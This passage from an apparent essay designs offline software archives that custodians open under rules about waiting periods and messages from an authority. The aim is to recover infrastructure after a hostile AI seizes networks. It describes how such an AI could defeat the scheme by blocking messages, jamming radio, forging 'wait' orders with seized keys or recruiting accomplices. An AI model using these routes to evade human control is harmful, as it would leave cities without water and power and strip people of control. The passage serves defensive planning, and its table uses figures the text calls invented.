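A longer wait prevents needless openings but leaves people without help for longer in a real disaster. The table uses invented figures and assumes that ordinary faults silence the authority 15 times in 30 years, and that half of the remaining silences end every five days. It ignores the messengers, who would discover many of these faults sooner.

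| Waiting period | Needless openings expected in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 3.8 |
| 20 days | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 0.2 |
| 60 days | 0.004 |

Each extra ten days of waiting cuts the expected number of needless openings by three quarters. Extending the wait from 10 days to 30 prevents three or four of them, while extending it from 30 to 60 prevents only about 0.2 more and could leave a city without clean pump controllers for another month.

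Real faults would not follow such a neat pattern, because a war or an earthquake might cut communications for months. Custodians should record every late or missing message so that they can base the period on experience. Gower says an independent group in the Ministry of Defence similarly analyses how reliably communications worked on every submarine patrol since 1968.

The archive's supplies limit how long custodians can wait for a valid order. Custodians with food and fuel for 60 days must wait less than that, because they need enough left over to do some useful work after opening.

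### Should silence ever be enough?

The main argument for letting custodians open the archive offline when no order arrives is that blocking messages is probably the easiest thing for the AI to do. If the archive can't be opened without an order, the AI can keep it shut by blocking messages. When custodians can open it anyway, blocking messages leads engineers to start building clean machines that the AI cannot reach. The letters of last resort similarly make it less useful for an enemy to cut off the submarines.

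A mistaken opening also does little lasting damage. Custodians can stop when a valid "wait" message arrives, then reseal what they have used or ask for a replacement.

None of this applies to reconnection. Custodians can't infer from silence that a waterworks is free of the AI, and they are especially likely to hear nothing while the AI still controls the networks. If a rule allowed reconnection after 90 days of silence, the AI could reach the clean machines by jamming the radio for that long.

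One objection is that the AI might want the archive open. It could have an accomplice among the engineers, or hope to learn which software they would use. If every archive in a country had the same waiting period, the AI could make them all open together by cutting off their communications at once. If the periods were instead 30, 60 and 120 days, say, a 40-day blackout would open only one. At least one archive could also have a standing order never to open without a message.

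A more serious objection is that people may open the archive and then go on to reconnect it. Engineers with working machines in a city without water would be under great pressure to connect them, and a written rule might not stop them. A second safe like the one on US submarines would help, because the standing order could give the custodians everything they need to open the archive but not the combination they need to reconnect it. They could still drill through the safe, but they would have to break the rule deliberately and in front of one another.

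The AI could also defeat the scheme by seizing the authority's keys and sending valid "wait" messages for years, so that the custodians never start counting. Messengers who visited the members in person every few months, even when messages were arriving normally, might notice the seizure.

Custodians should never reconnect the archive without a valid order, even if every member of the authority is dead. This may seem too strict, since nobody could then order a reconnection, however safe it had become. But deputies on the printed list might survive, and the archive could do a great deal of good without any connection. Engineers could copy its software onto clean machines and carry them to other waterworks and power stations, where each would run as a closed system. If no member or deputy ever appeared, a new government would eventually have to appoint another authority and introduce its members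 to the custodians in person. That might take years, but the closed systems could keep running in the meantime.
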